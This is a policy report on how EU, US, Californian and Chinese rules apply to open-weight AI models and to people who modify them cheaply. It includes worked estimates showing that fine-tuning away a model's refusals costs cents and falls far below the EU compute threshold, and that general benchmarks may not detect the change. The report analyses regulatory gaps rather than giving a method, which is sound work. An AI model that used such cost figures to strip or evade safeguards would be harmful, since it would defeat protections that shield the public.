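The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, even if the model is free. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

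Under the EU AI Act, most of a provider's duties depend on two thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

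| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

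To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The developer may still forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. It must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, but it need not publish the training code, so the Act's standard for open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

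The exemption mostly removes paperwork, and it does not cover open models with systemic risk. A provider cannot avoid that classification by pointing to refusals or other safeguards. However, Gomes warns that small models, which people can run and modify on their own computers, may fall below the thresholds for the most substantial duties.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

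### What the Code of Practice expects

A provider can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers that don't sign the code have to show that they comply another way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter.

Companies that sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and the Code lists fine-tuning as an example. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model. If a plausible attacker could use majority voting to improve a model's answers, a developer who tried only better prompts would not meet this requirement.

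The Code gives no budget for an attacker who fine-tunes published weights, though it is specific about thieves who might steal unpublished ones. It describes one class of thief as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of people who fine-tune published weights would let the authorities check whether a developer had considered a realistic attacker.

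Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and the developer must consider its release strategy. Refusals alone should therefore not be enough for an open model that would be dangerous without them. Samwald and colleagues list refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with filtering the training data and delaying the release of the weights.

Unlike most company policies, the Code clearly covers the case where someone else invents a cheaper method. Before release, the developer must write down the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. It must reassess the model if one of them occurs, or if new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A label-free method that greatly increased a model's dangerous skills would be such a development.

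The Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling a model, but by then the weights may be public, and a developer can only take down its own copy. The safety margin is a more useful protection. Developers must set it before release and allow for weak elicitation and later improvements in capability. The Code leaves it to developers to justify the margin's size.

The Code also lets a developer skip outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which could allow a risky open model to be released without that testing. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, but models with equal scores can respond very differently to fine-tuning, as two of the OLMo checkpoints did. The developer must also know of no differences that would materially raise the risk, but it may not discover such a difference unless it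 fine-tunes both models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change is significant enough. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

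A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the new model's risks.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. Thousands of people adapt open models for harmless purposes, such as diagnosing crop disease, and few could afford a lawyer to tell them whether they had become providers. The amount of computing used is fairly easy to estimate. A fixed number of operations would be unfair, because training on the same text takes more computing for a large model than for a small one. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to reach it as modifiers use more computing.

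The one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the assessment as case by case. On that reading, a modification that used very little compute could count as significant if it made a model much more dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. A modifier who relied on the FAQ would expect not to become a provider if they stayed well below it.

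### How far below the line cheap fine-tuning falls

Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The line is then 10²⁵. For a language model, the Commission approximates training computing as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The formula is meant for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them, so P here is the number active at one time, which is 41 billion in this example. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes

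6 × (41 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about four million times higher than this. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

Label-free reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model has to write many answers. Suppose it writes 64 answers of 1,000 tokens to each of 10,000 questions, then trains on them all. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the trainer discards. Writing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so writing and training together take about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

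The table compares several modifications of this model. The costs assume $4 per chip-hour, as in the earlier estimate for filtered models, and 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a rate based on one of the Commission's examples.

| Modification | Operations | How far below the line | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals by training on 150,000 tokens | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 270 million times | $0.08 |
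| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 million times | $5 |
| Teaching a subject with 300 million tokens of specialist text | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 140,000 times | $160 |
| Majority-vote training on 10,000 questions | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 48,000 times | $470 |
| Reaching the one-third line | 10²⁵ | – | $22 million |

The real costs would be higher because small training runs use chips less efficiently and some fail. Even if they were ten times higher, all four modifications would remain far below the threshold. Removing refusals, eliciting latent skills and teaching new ones can therefore all fall outside the rule.

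A wealthy attacker can also stay below the line. The $2 million that each of the richest organisations had in the earlier worked example would buy about an eleventh of the computing needed to reach it. Any seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, would also be too small to reach the line for this model.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Removing refusals takes less computing than most harmless adaptations, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover most of those, including training a model to answer questions about crops.

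The Commission's way of counting computing has another weakness when a modifier uses distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The count leaves out the computing used to train the stronger model. This makes sense if the aim is to measure the modifier's own effort, but it means that a model can gain knowledge from a system that took a lot of computing to train while the modification still counts as small.

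### Measuring behaviour instead

A regulator could compare what the model does before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, explored this idea in a study for the Commission's research centre. They suggest comparing the two versions' capabilities across many tasks, or measuring how often they give the same answers. One such measure is

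κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If the versions agree 90 per cent of the time and would agree 60 per cent of the time by chance, κ is 0.75. A κ of 1 means they always agree. The regulator would treat the modified version as a new model if κ fell below some threshold.

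The regulator would have to include harmful requests and tests of dangerous skills to notice that a model's refusals had been removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals hardly changes a model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, so the original and modified versions would probably look almost identical on a general test.

Testing is also slower and more expensive than counting operations. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore considered simpler indicators, including computing, data and money, but concluded that experiments are needed to show whether these predict a change in behaviour. They propose modifying several models by common methods, varying the amount of training, and checking which indicator best predicts the change. Such a study could include majority voting and other label-free methods. The researchers know of no technique for predicting the most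 that a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will exist soon.

### Other European rules that apply to modifiers

Some European laws depend on a system's purpose or use, so they can apply even when a modification took very little computing. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers suppliers who intend such use, suppliers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system for this purpose. Mayer Brown gives the compliance deadline as 2 December 2026. Someone who fine-tunes an image model for a few dollars and offers it as a "nudifier" breaks the law, even though the modification is far below the one-third computing threshold.

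Using a model in a sensitive field can also create duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into the Act's high-risk category when someone adapts it for a new purpose. For example, a company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become responsible for meeting the high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for safety parts in regulated products.

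A business that supplies a modified model may also have to compensate people the model harms. Gomes cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes suppliers liable for defective products, including software. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It might therefore cover a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model, but not a hobbyist who uploads one for free.

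### The United States

The federal government has considered restricting open weights but has relied mainly on voluntary measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements for advanced models and commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024, the NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence to restrict the open models of the time. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the marginal risk of open models and be ready to act if that risk grew. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework that specifically covered the development or release of open weights.

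An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Export controls would be much weaker against an open model, because nobody can recall it after release.

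In September 2026, companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists six companies that have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The auditors could examine Meta's planned release of open weights. But Amazon, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which all released important open models in 2026, are not on the list. The commitments also do not bind anyone who later modifies a signatory's model.

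The government also tests open models itself, but its assessment of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect the release.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and makes no exception for open weights. Developers must publish information about a new model before they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold in California's law.

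California counts computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. However, a person is a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing themselves. Someone who spends $5 modifying a model that took 10²⁶ operations therefore doesn't take on the original developer's duties.

New York's RAISE Act also concentrates on large developers. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The bill legislators first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Even that provision would not have covered anyone in the earlier worked example.

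### China

China's main rules for generative AI concern services offered to the public. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

A company that offers an AI service to the public in mainland China is responsible for what the service produces, whoever trained the underlying model. A business that fine-tunes an open model and builds a public chatbot on it therefore has legal duties there, even if the fine-tuning cost almost nothing. The rule is simpler than the EU's, but it doesn't cover someone who modifies a model privately and offers no service to the public there.

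The government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The series gives guidance on managing AI risks but does not itself make someone who modifies a model legally responsible.

### Responsibility for a cheaply modified model

Suppose a company publishes a powerful model, and a stranger spends $500 making it better at hacking and puts the new version online for free. A criminal then downloads it and uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal is responsible for the attack under ordinary criminal law everywhere. The table compares the duties of the company and the stranger under the rules described above.

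| Rules | The company that published the original | The stranger who published the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must assess and reduce the risk if the model has systemic risk | Probably no duties as a provider, because the change used so little computing |
| US federal measures | Voluntary commitments, if it made any | None specific to AI |
| California | Must publish safety information if the model is above the threshold | None, unless the stranger's own training is above the threshold |
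| China's Interim Measures | Responsible for any public service it offers | Responsible only if they offer a public service |

The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the owner of the site that hosts it. A site that hosts a modified model therefore doesn't take on the duties of model providers under the EU's AI Act, though hosting sites have their own rules about what people may upload.

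If the original company were liable for every modified version, it would have a strong reason to test its weights, but few companies would publish any. A more reasonable rule would hold it responsible for changes it could have foreseen. The Commission's guidelines already tend toward this rule. One reason they give for the one-third threshold is that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment.

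Anyone releasing weights today can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. Methods such as majority voting are also public, so a developer has little excuse for ignoring them. It is harder to blame the developer if someone invents a much better method a year after the release. If an anonymous person uses that method and spends only $500, the criminal who misuses the modified model may be the only person responsible for it under these rules.
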